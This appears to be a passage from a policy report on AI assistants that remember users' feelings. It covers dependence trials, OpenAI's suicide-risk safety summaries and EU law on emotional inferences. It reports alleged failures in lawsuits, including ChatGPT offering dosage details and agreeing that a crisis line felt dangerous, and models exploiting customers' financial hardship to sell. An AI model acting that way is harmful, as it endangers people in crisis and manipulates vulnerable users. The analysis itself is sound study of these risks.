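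One reason is that neither trial isolated the effect of remembering feelings. The summaries in Kirk's trial also covered facts, preferences and earlier advice, and half of the participants were discussing government policy, so the model had few feelings to remember from them. The main analysis averages over policy and emotional conversations and doesn't test whether memory mattered more in the emotional ones.

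The paid volunteers also had no opportunity to leave for a competitor. According to the theory, a detailed profile makes an assistant harder to leave, but a few weeks of short conversations give users little to lose, and the researchers set the end date.

The trials were also too small to detect an effect confined to a few people. Suppose memory increased the share of users who become seriously dependent from 2% to 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, a trial would need this many people in each group:

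7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

In Kirk's trial, about 1,000 people used an assistant with memory and about 1,000 used one without. In a product with hundreds of millions of users, an increase of one percentage point in the share who become dependent would mean millions more dependent people.

A trial to settle the matter could use the same three groups as the manipulation study proposed in the previous section: full memory, memory without feelings, and no memory. The assistants would have to speak equally warmly in all three. The trial would need about 11,400 people, 3,800 in each group, and should run for at least six months and include people who already use an assistant heavily. The researchers would record how much participants chose to use the assistant and how often they saw friends. They would also ask participants to stop using it for a week, and offer them money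 to move to a rival assistant that knew nothing about them. The sum participants demanded would directly measure the cost of leaving.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

Some studies have found that AI companions help their users. De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that talking to a companion reduced loneliness, and that it continued to do so over a week of daily use. Longer trials are less encouraging.

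People in the four-week ChatGPT trial were slightly less lonely at the end but also socialised less. Fang, Liu and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot and say that holidays or the season might explain both changes. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's mood was better after talking to a friendly version of the chatbot than to a cold one, but this benefit faded over the month. By the end, neither friendliness nor memory had made a detectable difference to loneliness or social connection. People who had spent the month discussing their emotions had marginally worse emotional health than people who had discussed policy. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that few studies of AI for mental health include a follow-up, and that in those that did, earlier improvements shrank or disappeared.

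Relief and dependence can also occur together. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of existing users of companion apps, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. The group it calls "Fulfilled Dependent Users" had among the highest scores for problematic use. If a companion makes someone feel better every evening, that benefit is also the reason they would find it hard to stop.

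### When the companion changes

Replika's users lost a familiar companion in February 2023, when the app's characters, which many people had treated as romantic partners, suddenly began to reject sexual advances. Samantha Cole reported in *Vice* that users were in crisis, under a headline that quoted one saying it was "hurting like hell". Later that year, *Business Insider* described people grieving after another companion app, Soulmate, abruptly shut down. Kirk and colleagues call such reports circumstantial. These accounts come from people upset enough to talk to a journalist or post online, so they show that the distress happens but not how often.

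The Replika case, sometimes cited as evidence about memory, involved a change in the characters' behaviour rather than their memory. Something similar happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI* discusses the reaction of Reddit users who had formed serious relationships with AI characters. Those users missed the old model's manner of speaking, even though their profiles remained in ChatGPT's saved memories, which carried over to the new model.

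Deleting an AI's memories can hurt users too. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a questionnaire about attachment to AI, includes a breakup-like reaction to the deletion of an AI's memory among the features of emotional dependence. It doesn't estimate how many people react this way.

Kirk's trial offers a rough measure of milder cases. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. Among participants who had talked to the AI for a month, 44% said goodbye, though some were probably just being polite. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high in this group as among people who had talked to the AI only once. With most versions of the model, between 2% and 3.5% of those who said goodbye felt worse for it, but with the coldest version 16% did.

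The effect of deleting emotional profiles depends largely on who decides and when. A user who erases her own profile has chosen to lose it. If a company or a regulator erases every profile overnight, most users may not notice, but those who do will tend to be the most attached. Advance notice would help them, and a copy of what the assistant had stored might too. Letting notes expire after a few weeks would largely avoid the problem, because nobody would have years of them to lose.

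### Who is most at risk?

People worry most about children and teenagers, but the OpenAI–MIT trial and Kirk's trial admitted only adults, so neither measured effects on younger users. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of American teenagers had used AI companions, and lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. The lawsuits contain serious allegations about individual cases, but they can't show how common such harm is or whether memory played any part. There are good reasons to be more careful with people who are still learning how friendships work, but those reasons come from general knowledge about adolescents. The only hint about age in the OpenAI–MIT trial is an exploratory finding that older participants, rather than younger ones, tended to end up more dependent.

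For isolated people the evidence is somewhat better, though nearly all of it is correlational. In Fang, Liu and colleagues' data, people who had used companion chatbots before the trial were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end of it, as were those who trusted it more. People who saw it as a friend were more dependent and socialised less. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, quotes one who was sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". That person was evidently isolated already, and we can't tell from this account whether the assistant was making things worse or was the only thing helping that evening.

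Researchers know least about people in crisis. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It says some people show signs of more than one problem, including emotional reliance, but doesn't say how many. No trial has tested whether memory makes people in crisis more dependent. Running one ethically would be hard, because half the participants would have to use an assistant with no record of their earlier conversations.

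## What would be lost if assistants could not remember a user's distress?

Preventing an assistant from seeing its earlier conversations with people in crisis would be risky, because a question that looks harmless on its own can be alarming after what the same person wrote the day before. Suppose Tomas, who takes prescribed sleeping tablets, writes on Sunday night that he can't see the point of going on and that his family would be better off without him. On Monday he opens a new chat and asks how many of the tablets it is safe to take at once.

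Most people who ask this are being careful. They may have forgotten whether they took last night's dose, or the usual dose may have stopped working. An assistant with no record of Sunday could reasonably reply by stating the maximum dose and the effects of exceeding it. With a record, it could leave out the details of an overdose, ask Tomas whether he is thinking of harming himself, and give him the number of a crisis line. Searching his old chats might not turn up Sunday's message, because it doesn't mention tablets.

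Some invented figures show how much the earlier chat matters. Suppose 1 in 200 people who ask this question intend to harm themselves, and a despairing chat the day before is 50 times as common among them as among the rest. For someone who had such a chat, the odds of harmful intent are:

(1 / 199) × 50 ≈ 0.25

The probability rises from 0.5% to about 20%. Four out of five people in Tomas's position would still be asking innocently, but for them the extra caution only means answering an unnecessary question and perhaps calling a pharmacist.

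A friend who had heard Sunday's remark would probably see the connection too, but the user may not have told a friend. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before she died, confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but at first they thought job-hunting was the cause.

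### How OpenAI's safety summaries work

OpenAI built its safety summaries, short-lived notes kept separate from ordinary memory, for cases like Tomas's. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), the summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and are written by a model trained for safety reasoning. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider, and for how long. OpenAI does not state the threshold for creating one.

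A summary about Tomas might read, "On Sunday the user wrote that his family would manage better without him." If he asked for a lasagne recipe on Tuesday, the summary should have no effect, because ChatGPT is supposed to use these summaries only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If he then asked about the tablets, the summary could lead ChatGPT to withhold some details or steer him towards help.

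If the summaries are kept separate from ordinary personalisation, much of the worry about manipulation is addressed, because the software that tailors ordinary replies can't use them. Outsiders have only the company's description to judge whether the separation holds.

As described, a summary changes ChatGPT's reply but doesn't alert anyone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes separate arrangements for alerting people. Trained staff review accounts that automated systems have flagged. The company may notify a teenager's parents of possible acute distress if they have linked their accounts, and it contacts the police about imminent and credible threats to other people. In April 2026 it also announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact.

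### What the test results can show

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and reported how much the rate of safe responses had improved.

| When the risk becomes clear | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across separate conversations | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row is relevant to storage. Its results are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The results combine the effects of the summaries and of new training in how to use them, so they don't show how much the summaries contributed on their own.

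OpenAI does not give the rates behind these percentages. If 39% is a relative increase, the old rate of safe responses can't have been above 72%, or the new one would exceed 100%:

1 / 1.39 ≈ 0.72

ChatGPT must therefore have failed in at least 28% of these cases before the update, or at least 39% if OpenAI meant percentage points. How often it fails now is unknown, because a success rate that rose from 30% to 42% and one that rose from 70% to 97% would both have improved by about 39%. Tomas would be much safer with the second. The tests were deliberately hard, though, so failures should be less common in everyday use.

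The company also scored the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. The factuality average could mean that two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest scored 5, in which case the errors were probably minor. But the average would be almost the same if about one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. A false record that someone talked about suicide matters much more than a small mistake about a date.

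In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, which is good evidence that the feature doesn't spoil everyday conversation. But this comparison doesn't measure how many people have a summary they shouldn't. Because real danger is rare, even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms.

None of these tests measured outcomes for real users. They count a reply as safe if experts would approve of it, but a real user might ignore it, or close the window and look for the answer elsewhere. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) evaluated a mental-health chatbot called Ash on about 20,000 real conversations as well as on standard test sets. The researchers ran the test sets on the model without the app's crisis banners and other safeguards, so those scores describe only one part of the product.

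The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, and that no parental alerts arrived. This is a reason to test finished products independently rather than rely on a company's account of its own safeguards. It isn't evidence that safety summaries fail, because parental alerts are a different feature.

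### A medication question in a real case

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, is suing OpenAI, and her complaint, *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), includes a question very similar to Tomas's. The details that follow are her allegations, not court findings.

In March 2024, Alice first told ChatGPT that she wanted to die, and it urged her to contact emergency services or a crisis line. In April 2025 she asked it about methods of suicide. That summer she asked several times what taking a dangerous amount of an antipsychotic drug would do. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave a long factual answer and offered to discuss dosages and "what's considered dangerous".

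Kristie Carrier alleges that ChatGPT already had her daughter Alice's medical history and suicidal thoughts stored in its memory, which was on by default. She says the product used this profile to keep Alice engaged, and cites relationship advice from May 2025 that drew on Alice's earlier remarks about feeling unloved.

This supports the case for a dedicated safety note, because ordinary memory apparently contained the warning but didn't make the answer about medication more careful. But it also weakens any claim that storage alone protects people. Many of the replies that Kristie Carrier objects to most came in conversations where Alice spoke openly about suicide, so the danger was clear without a record of earlier chats. ChatGPT suggested a crisis line, but when Alice rejected the idea, it allegedly agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous".

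The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 aged 16, describe a similar failure in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. They say the model was nevertheless programmed to assume innocent intent at each new interaction. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having risk factors for years before he used it. Both sides' numbers could be correct, but the number of referrals would not show whether later replies took the earlier warnings into account.

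The case for remembering distress also depends on the kind of product. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) scores chatbots separately on their awareness of risk and on how they intervene. Companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per trial, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose models. An exception that lets ChatGPT store signs of danger would therefore be harder to justify for a companion app, which is more likely to respond badly to them.

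### After the crisis

Clinicians worry about the weeks after a crisis as well as the crisis itself, because the risk may stay high. *Remembering Is Not Enough* cites clinical research in which support during those weeks reduced later danger. An assistant with memory could in principle provide some of that support by asking Tomas the following week how he has been.

The same paper tested how well an assistant with memory does this, using 14,256 simulated histories of 60 sessions each, based on the real chats of 22 people. In two-thirds of the histories, the simulated user went through a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. The assistant was a Gemma model with a memory system modelled on those of commercial chatbots. Other language models judged its replies by criteria developed with mental-health professionals.

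The assistant did something the clinicians would call unproductive in fewer than 2% of later sessions, and something they recommended in 69%. But it often left out support they expected, most commonly following up or helping the user plan what to do next.

| Type of crisis | Sessions with missing support, if the user didn't mention the crisis again | Sessions with missing support, if the user did |
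|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 59% | 31% |
| Self-harm | 61% | 38% |
| Anxiety | 83% | 67% |

The assistant had memory in every simulation, so the experiment can't show how much worse it would have done without memory. It does show that having a record of a crisis was not enough to produce good follow-up, and that the assistant did better when users raised the subject themselves. When users had recovered from an anxiety crisis and didn't bring it up again, 42% of the advice was still meant for an earlier stage of recovery.

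ChatGPT uses safety summaries only when a serious safety concern arises, so they would not prompt it to ask Tomas how his week went. A broader rule would allow that question, but it would also mean that an assistant could remind someone planning a holiday of a terrible Sunday they wanted to forget.

### The notes that stay on

Tomas may have turned memory off because he didn't want ChatGPT to keep anything like this, but that setting doesn't affect the safety notes. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may use safety context even in a temporary chat, whatever the user's personalisation settings.

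He also can't find out how long a safety summary lasts. OpenAI may keep copies of temporary chats and logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Its public account gives no exact period for safety summaries, so Sunday's message might affect replies for a week or for a year.

One argument against an opt-out is that it would remove protection from the people who need it. Someone who is ashamed of suicidal thoughts, or who doesn't want to be stopped, has more reason than most to turn memory off. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, points out that clinicians have a duty to break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and asks whether AI should do the same. A safety summary is less intrusive than breaking confidentiality because it informs only the next reply. Some US states require companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, although a protocol need not involve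 stored notes.

This is a good argument against an opt-out that takes effect in the middle of a crisis, but a poor one against offering any choice at all. OpenAI could let people opt out with a delay of, say, two weeks. A decision made on a calm day would still count, but one made in a crisis on Sunday night would not remove the protection on Monday.

The argument also gives no reason to hide how long the notes are kept. In Tomas's case, they need to last for days or weeks. Secrecy might be justified when someone plans to hurt other people, because they could wait for a published period to run out. But if someone considering suicide waited a month for the notes to expire, the delay itself would be welcome.

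Compulsory notes also carry a risk. People may confide in a chatbot because they expect no consequences. If they learn that it keeps notes they can't refuse, some will stop mentioning suicide, and the notes will protect fewer people. OpenAI's published tests don't measure this effect, so the claim that compulsory notes save more people than optional ones remains a reasonable guess.

Companies may be able to reduce the conflict by changing who can read the records. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI has a system that detects cyber risks developing over several interactions without needing access to sensitive customer data. Anthropic maintains that security requires retaining data. OpenAI's approach might not work for suicide risk, but it weakens the assumption that companies must keep readable records to protect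 users.

### Less urgent benefits

Memory can also spare people from repeating a painful history. A woman whose son has died shouldn't have to explain this every time she wants help with a school form for his sister. *Remembering Is Not Enough* cites work by Zaman and Hoque, who found that chatbot memory built up context that could support effective health advice, particularly for women in places with struggling health systems and long waits. It would serve the mother best to store her own words, such as "My son died in 2023. Please don't bring it up unless I do," because a note saying "User is grieving" would leave out her instruction.

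Some people want to track their moods. Petra could rate each day out of ten and ask for a weekly average, which the assistant could calculate from the dates and numbers. An assistant could go further and warn her about a decline she hadn't noticed. Blashki, writing as a clinician, calls that prospect "genuinely exciting", but cautions that people readily absorb outside judgements into their view of themselves. If the assistant said "You asked about sleep on nine nights this month" rather than "You are burning out", Petra could draw her own conclusion.

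A therapist might also use an assistant's records to follow a patient between appointments, and could correct mistakes in them. For now, ChatGPT's newer memory is badly suited to this. OpenAI turns it off by default in its healthcare product, excludes it from the contract that covers patient data under US health privacy law, and tells customers not to enter such data while using it.

The evidence that memory itself improves mental health is weaker than the examples suggest. *Remembering Is Not Enough* cites studies, including a randomised trial, in which people who used chatbots had fewer symptoms of conditions such as depression and anxiety within weeks. Those results are for whole products, and memory may have contributed little to them. When Kirk and colleagues randomised memory separately, they found no significant effect on emotional health after a month.

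### What has to be inferred?

Most of these benefits depend on keeping what a person said, with its date.

| Benefit | A record that would be enough | Does it need an emotion inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Caution after a clear statement of despair | The statement itself | No, though software must judge that it is worth keeping |
| Caution after indirect signs of danger | "May be at risk", with the signs listed | Yes |
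| Not repeating a painful history | The user's own account | No |
| Mood tracking on request | Dates and ratings | No |
| Unrequested warning of a decline | A pattern across months of chats | Yes |
| Continuity in supervised care | A summary the patient has approved | Usually not |

A ban on storing inferences would therefore preserve four of the six, provided assistants could still store feelings that users state. It would rule out unrequested warnings about a decline, though users could be allowed to opt in to them. The serious loss would be protection for people who hint at suicide but never mention it outright.

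Assistants often fail to respond when users hint at suicide risk. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with adolescents and found that instructions about the user's age reduced failures across all its safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%, but failures to respond to indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%. A stored note could help a chatbot connect hints from different days, but only if the system identifies the first hint as worth storing.

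## How does European Union law treat stored emotional inferences?

No EU law deals specifically with what an AI assistant stores about its users' feelings. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found no specific EU framework even for AI companions, though general laws may cover them. The two most relevant are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their use, and the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and regulates what organisations do with information about identifiable people. How the AI Act's emotion rules apply to a stored note about someone's mood depends on how the software inferred that mood, while the GDPR's treatment of the note depends more on what it contains and why the company keeps it.

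### What the AI Act calls emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system "for the purpose ..." from their biometric data. Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives sadness, anger, shame and amusement as examples of emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes merely detecting a frown or a raised voice, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion.

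Software that records "Petra sounds tired" may escape the rules that apply to "Petra sounds sad", because the EU AI Act doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, though the two can be hard to tell apart by ear. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* discusses how fine this distinction is, and adds that the Act doesn't distinguish moods from emotions. A company gains little by calling an emotion an "attitude", because the European Commission's guidelines treat the two as equivalent.

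Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Lawmakers were concerned about unreliable software and about the power that employers and schools have over people. The Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, to include recruitment and virtual workspaces, and the Dutch data protection authority also includes working from home. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. If an insurance firm gave its staff a voice assistant that noted when they sounded anxious, the ban would apply even when they used it at home.

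The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but both are narrow under the guidelines. Therapeutic software must be a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing fraud doesn't count. General monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't qualify, so Petra's firm couldn't defend its assistant by saying the monitoring was for her own good. An employer that qualifies for an exception may use the data only for that medical or safety purpose.

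Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers intentions as well as emotions, because Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. Freshfields reads the guidelines as including intentions, while the Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unclear. This could matter for software meant to detect suicidal intent in a student's voice, although the safety exception might well permit it.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk", so its makers must manage risks, document and test the system, and allow for human oversight. Organisations that use such a system must inform the people exposed to it.

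| How and where software infers the emotion | Rule in the AI Act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| From a voice or face, at work or in education | Ban, with medical and safety exceptions | Since 2 February 2025 |
| From a voice or face, elsewhere | Duty to inform people | Since 2 August 2026 |
| From a voice or face, elsewhere | High-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 |
| From written words, anywhere | None of these | Not applicable |

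The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act that July, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were running late. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by December 2027 will have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them later. A voice feature launched in 2026 could therefore avoid the duties for a while, though AI companies tend to change their products often.

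The duty to inform is lighter. William Fry's *Part 2* (2026) suggests that an emotion-tracking video game could show a prominent pop-up before play. A similar notice could tell Petra that an assistant analyses her voice for emotion, but Article 50(3) doesn't require the notice to list the assistant's conclusions about her.

### The same sadness, typed and spoken

Suppose Petra lives in Vienna and uses an AI assistant at home, on her own account. On Monday she types "I can't face work again", and the assistant infers from those words that she is sad. On Tuesday she says the same sentence aloud, and the assistant infers the same thing from her shaky voice.

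Tuesday's inference relies on biometric data, so the duty to inform applies now and the high-risk duties will follow. The workplace ban would also prohibit her employer's assistant from making that inference, unless an exception applied. None of these rules apply to Monday's inference, because it relies on written text. CMS and the Future of Privacy Forum both report that the Commission's guidelines put inference from written text outside the workplace ban. The duty to inform and the high-risk duties don't cover text either, because the definition of an emotion recognition system requires biometric data.

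EU law treats software as an emotion recognition system only if it infers emotions from biometric data. Freshfields notes that typing patterns count as biometric data, so the definition covers software that infers sadness from a user's long pauses between keystrokes, but not software that infers it from the words typed. Inferences from speech can also be biometric, but probably aren't if the assistant transcribes the recording and uses only the words.

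On both days the assistant saves the same note, "User is sad about work". The note doesn't show whether it came from her words or her voice. On Friday a text-only model reads it and softens its reply. Is anyone operating an emotion recognition system on Friday?

A model that reads a stored note about a user's emotions probably doesn't count as an emotion recognition system under the EU's AI Act, because it receives text and analyses no biometric data. A regulator could reply that a note inferred from the user's voice is still based on that voice, and that a company shouldn't be able to escape its obligations by writing the result down. That argument is strongest at work, where the original inference was illegal and keeping the note would let the employer go on benefiting from it. But the Act's emotion rules regulate the system that makes the inference, and don't limit how long a company may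 keep the result or which other software may read it. At the very least, a regulator would need the company to record which notes came from a voice, because an inspector couldn't otherwise tell them from other notes.

A good reason to treat text more leniently is that people choose their words, while few can control a tremor in their voice. Scientific reliability doesn't justify the difference, since language models' readings of the emotions in posts also often differed from the writers' own. A strict rule on text would also be hard to reconcile with ordinary conversation. An assistant that answers "my father died this morning" with condolences has inferred something about the user's feelings, and few people would want the law to require a permit for that. These are good arguments for letting software infer emotions from text during a conversation. They are much weaker arguments for letting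 a company keep the inference for a year, because the assistant could offer condolences without storing anything.

### When inferring emotions is a secondary function

Inferring feelings is at most a small part of what ChatGPT and Gemini do, so few people would call them emotion recognition systems. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the workplace ban covers systems that infer emotions as a secondary function, such as software that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer the speakers' emotions.

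The Act's definition covers systems "for the purpose of" inferring emotions, which suggests that an incidental ability doesn't count. However, the Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from its maker's instructions, advertising and technical documents, and a system can have more than one purpose. A company that advertises emotion detection, as Google does with "affective dialog", would struggle to argue that it never intended the software to infer emotions.

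The harder case is a speech model that answers a shaky voice gently because it learned to do so from recordings of people talking. Nobody built an emotion detector, and the word "sad" may never appear in the process. Memory makes such a case easier to decide. Once the assistant writes "Sounded upset on 10 March", it has inferred an emotion, and the company has built the feature that stores that inference. The company could still say that the memory was meant for useful facts in general, but that would be less convincing if thousands of accounts contained similar notes and it did nothing to filter them out.

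### Two bans that also cover text

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices. Two of them, manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, are banned whatever kind of data is involved, including typed messages and stored notes. Both bans have been in force since February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

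| Condition | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on the person | Appreciably impairs an informed decision and leads to a choice they would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts their behaviour |
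| Harm | Significant, and either actual or reasonably likely | The same |

A regulator must show that all the conditions in a column are met, which can be difficult, as in the case of Petra's income insurance. Suppose the assistant uses its note about her dread of work to pitch the expensive policy late at night, and she buys it. The timing may well count as manipulative. It is harder to show that she wouldn't have bought the policy anyway, and harder still to show significant harm, because overpaying by €15 a month for real insurance is unlikely to qualify. The ban would be much more likely to apply if the assistant had sold her a ruinous loan or talked her out of seeing a doctor.

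Article 5(1)(b) fits her case even less well, because sadness isn't one of the vulnerabilities it lists. The Act uses another EU law's definition of disability, which refers to long-term impairments, so years of severe depression could qualify but not three bad evenings. Financial hardship is a more promising ground. When Jiang and colleagues told models to sell to customers who were short of money, many of the models used the shortage as leverage. But recital 29 gives extreme poverty as its example of a vulnerable economic situation, and an airline passenger who badly needs a refund may not be poor enough to qualify.

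The bans apply even if the company didn't intend to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. Under Recital 29, the harm can also accumulate over time. A companion app does no significant harm by delaying a lonely user's goodbye by a minute on one evening, but a regulator could argue that a year of such delays does.

Even so, regulators rarely see the conversations. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* argues that existing EU rules will be difficult to enforce against emotional AI because many of the harms occur in private and affect users unevenly. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the AI Act's safeguards in this area "feeble". Orrick reports that the 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising assistants built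 on their maker's own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. That puts the expertise in one place but doesn't make the evidence easier to find.

Ordinary consumer law fits the insurance pitch better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids aggressive selling, whether or not it causes significant harm. In judging whether a seller used undue influence, courts consider whether it exploited a misfortune that was serious enough to impair the customer's judgement and "of which the trader is aware". Awareness is hard to prove in a shop, but an assistant's dated note about the customer's distress would be evidence against the company. A court would still have to decide whether a business is "aware" of something that only its software has recorded.

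### A guess about Petra is personal data

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, in its summary of the guidelines, that a practice the AI Act doesn't prohibit may still be illegal under the GDPR. The GDPR has no exception for text. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and in *Nowak* (2017) the EU Court of Justice held that this included an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam script. Opinions and assessments therefore count as well as facts, so "User is anxious about work" is personal data about Petra even if she isn't anxious.

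Writing the note is probably also *profiling*, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. Profiling is legal in itself. The strictest rules apply only when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. A gentler tone in an email has no such effect.

A company still needs one of the GDPR's legal bases to store the note. Three are realistic for a commercial assistant:

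- *Contract*: the company needs the note to provide the service Petra signed up for. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract. An assistant can draft an email without knowing that she dreads work, so this basis is weak, though a companion app sold on its ability to remember its users has a better case.
- *Legitimate interests*: the company has a genuine reason for keeping the note, needs it for that reason, and Petra's interests do not outweigh the company's. She can object. What she could reasonably expect counts in the balance, and few people expect a request for help with an email to produce a note on their nerves.
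- *Consent*: Petra agrees. Google relies on this in the EU for Gemini's use of past chats. Whether people understand what they are agreeing to is another matter.

Whichever legal basis it chooses, the company must also follow the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR. One of these, *purpose limitation*, bars it from reusing the note for a purpose incompatible with the original one. If the company recorded Petra's worries to adjust the assistant's tone and later began to sell advertising, using them to choose advertisements would almost certainly be incompatible. The company would need a new justification, most likely fresh consent. The rule formally protects users if a company's intentions worsen after it has stored emotional notes, but an outsider would find a breach hard to detect.

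*Accuracy* means that personal data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date. The company must take every reasonable step to fix or erase what is wrong. Nobody can verify "Petra is an anxious person", but a dated record of what she wrote is easy to check and stays true after she changes jobs. Dating a note and labelling it as an inference may therefore be the cheapest way for a company to comply, and fairer to her.

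*Storage limitation* means keeping data no longer than its purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, but a company must tell people how long it will keep their data or, if it can't, how it will decide. If a company keeps a note to help an assistant respond gently during a user's bad month, it is hard to see why it would need the note the following year.

### Budapest Bank

Hungary's data protection authority applied these principles to emotion inference in 2022. Budapest Bank had used software to analyse recorded customer-service calls for keywords and signs of emotion, so it could find unhappy customers and call them back. The bank stored the results with the recordings for 45 days, so this is one of the few cases any regulator has decided about stored emotional inferences.

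The bank relied on its legitimate interests to justify the analysis. The authority decided that the bank had not properly weighed those interests against the interests of customers and staff, had not told customers about the emotion analysis, and had given them no effective way to object. It fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000 at the time. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the bank had to stop analysing emotions in voices, and that the authority wanted employees' interests weighed separately because of their subordinate position.

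The authority did all this without classifying the voice data as biometric data under Article 9 of the GDPR. Data is biometric under the GDPR only if it can uniquely identify a person, a condition that the AI Act's definition omits. Software can detect anger in a voice without being able to identify the speaker. The bank still lost under the rules for ordinary personal data, which apply equally to a note based on Petra's typing.

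### When does "feels hopeless" become health data?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing special category data, including data about mental health, unless a listed exception applies. For a commercial assistant, the main exception is *explicit consent*, meaning a clear statement by the user that specifically covers the sensitive data. The assistant's provider would therefore usually need Petra's explicit consent to store a note about her mood if the note counts as health data.

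In the leading judgment on inferred data, C-184/20, the Court of Justice held in August 2022 that data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation, by comparison or reasoning, is special category data even though it reveals nothing sensitive directly. The head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania had objected to an anti-corruption law that required him to declare his private interests for publication online. The declaration would have included his partner's name, from which a reader could work out whether he was gay.

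The same reasoning applies to health. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court decided that an online order for medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data about the customer, even though the customer might be buying it for somebody else. In *Meta Platforms*, it held that Article 9 applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. A stored note that says "User may be depressed" is therefore health data even if the user is not depressed.

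No judgment settles where sadness ends and health begins, but these cases suggest something like the following:

| Note | Is it health data? |
|---|---|
| "Dreads Mondays" | Probably not, since it describes half the workforce |
| "Said on 3 March that she feels hopeless" | Arguable |
| "Has felt hopeless most weeks since January and sleeps badly" | Probably, because the pattern suggests depression |
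| "May be depressed" or "At risk of suicide" | Yes |

One objection is that this reasoning has no clear limit. A person can deduce something about health from a shopping list, a cancelled gym membership or an hour of silence, and if all of these need explicit consent, the special category is no longer distinct from ordinary personal data. Courts will presumably have to set a limit somewhere. But there is little reason to be lenient with an assistant, because it can make the deduction itself and may hold months of messages that show an ambiguous remark is part of a pattern. After a few weeks of consolidation, the second note in the table becomes the third.

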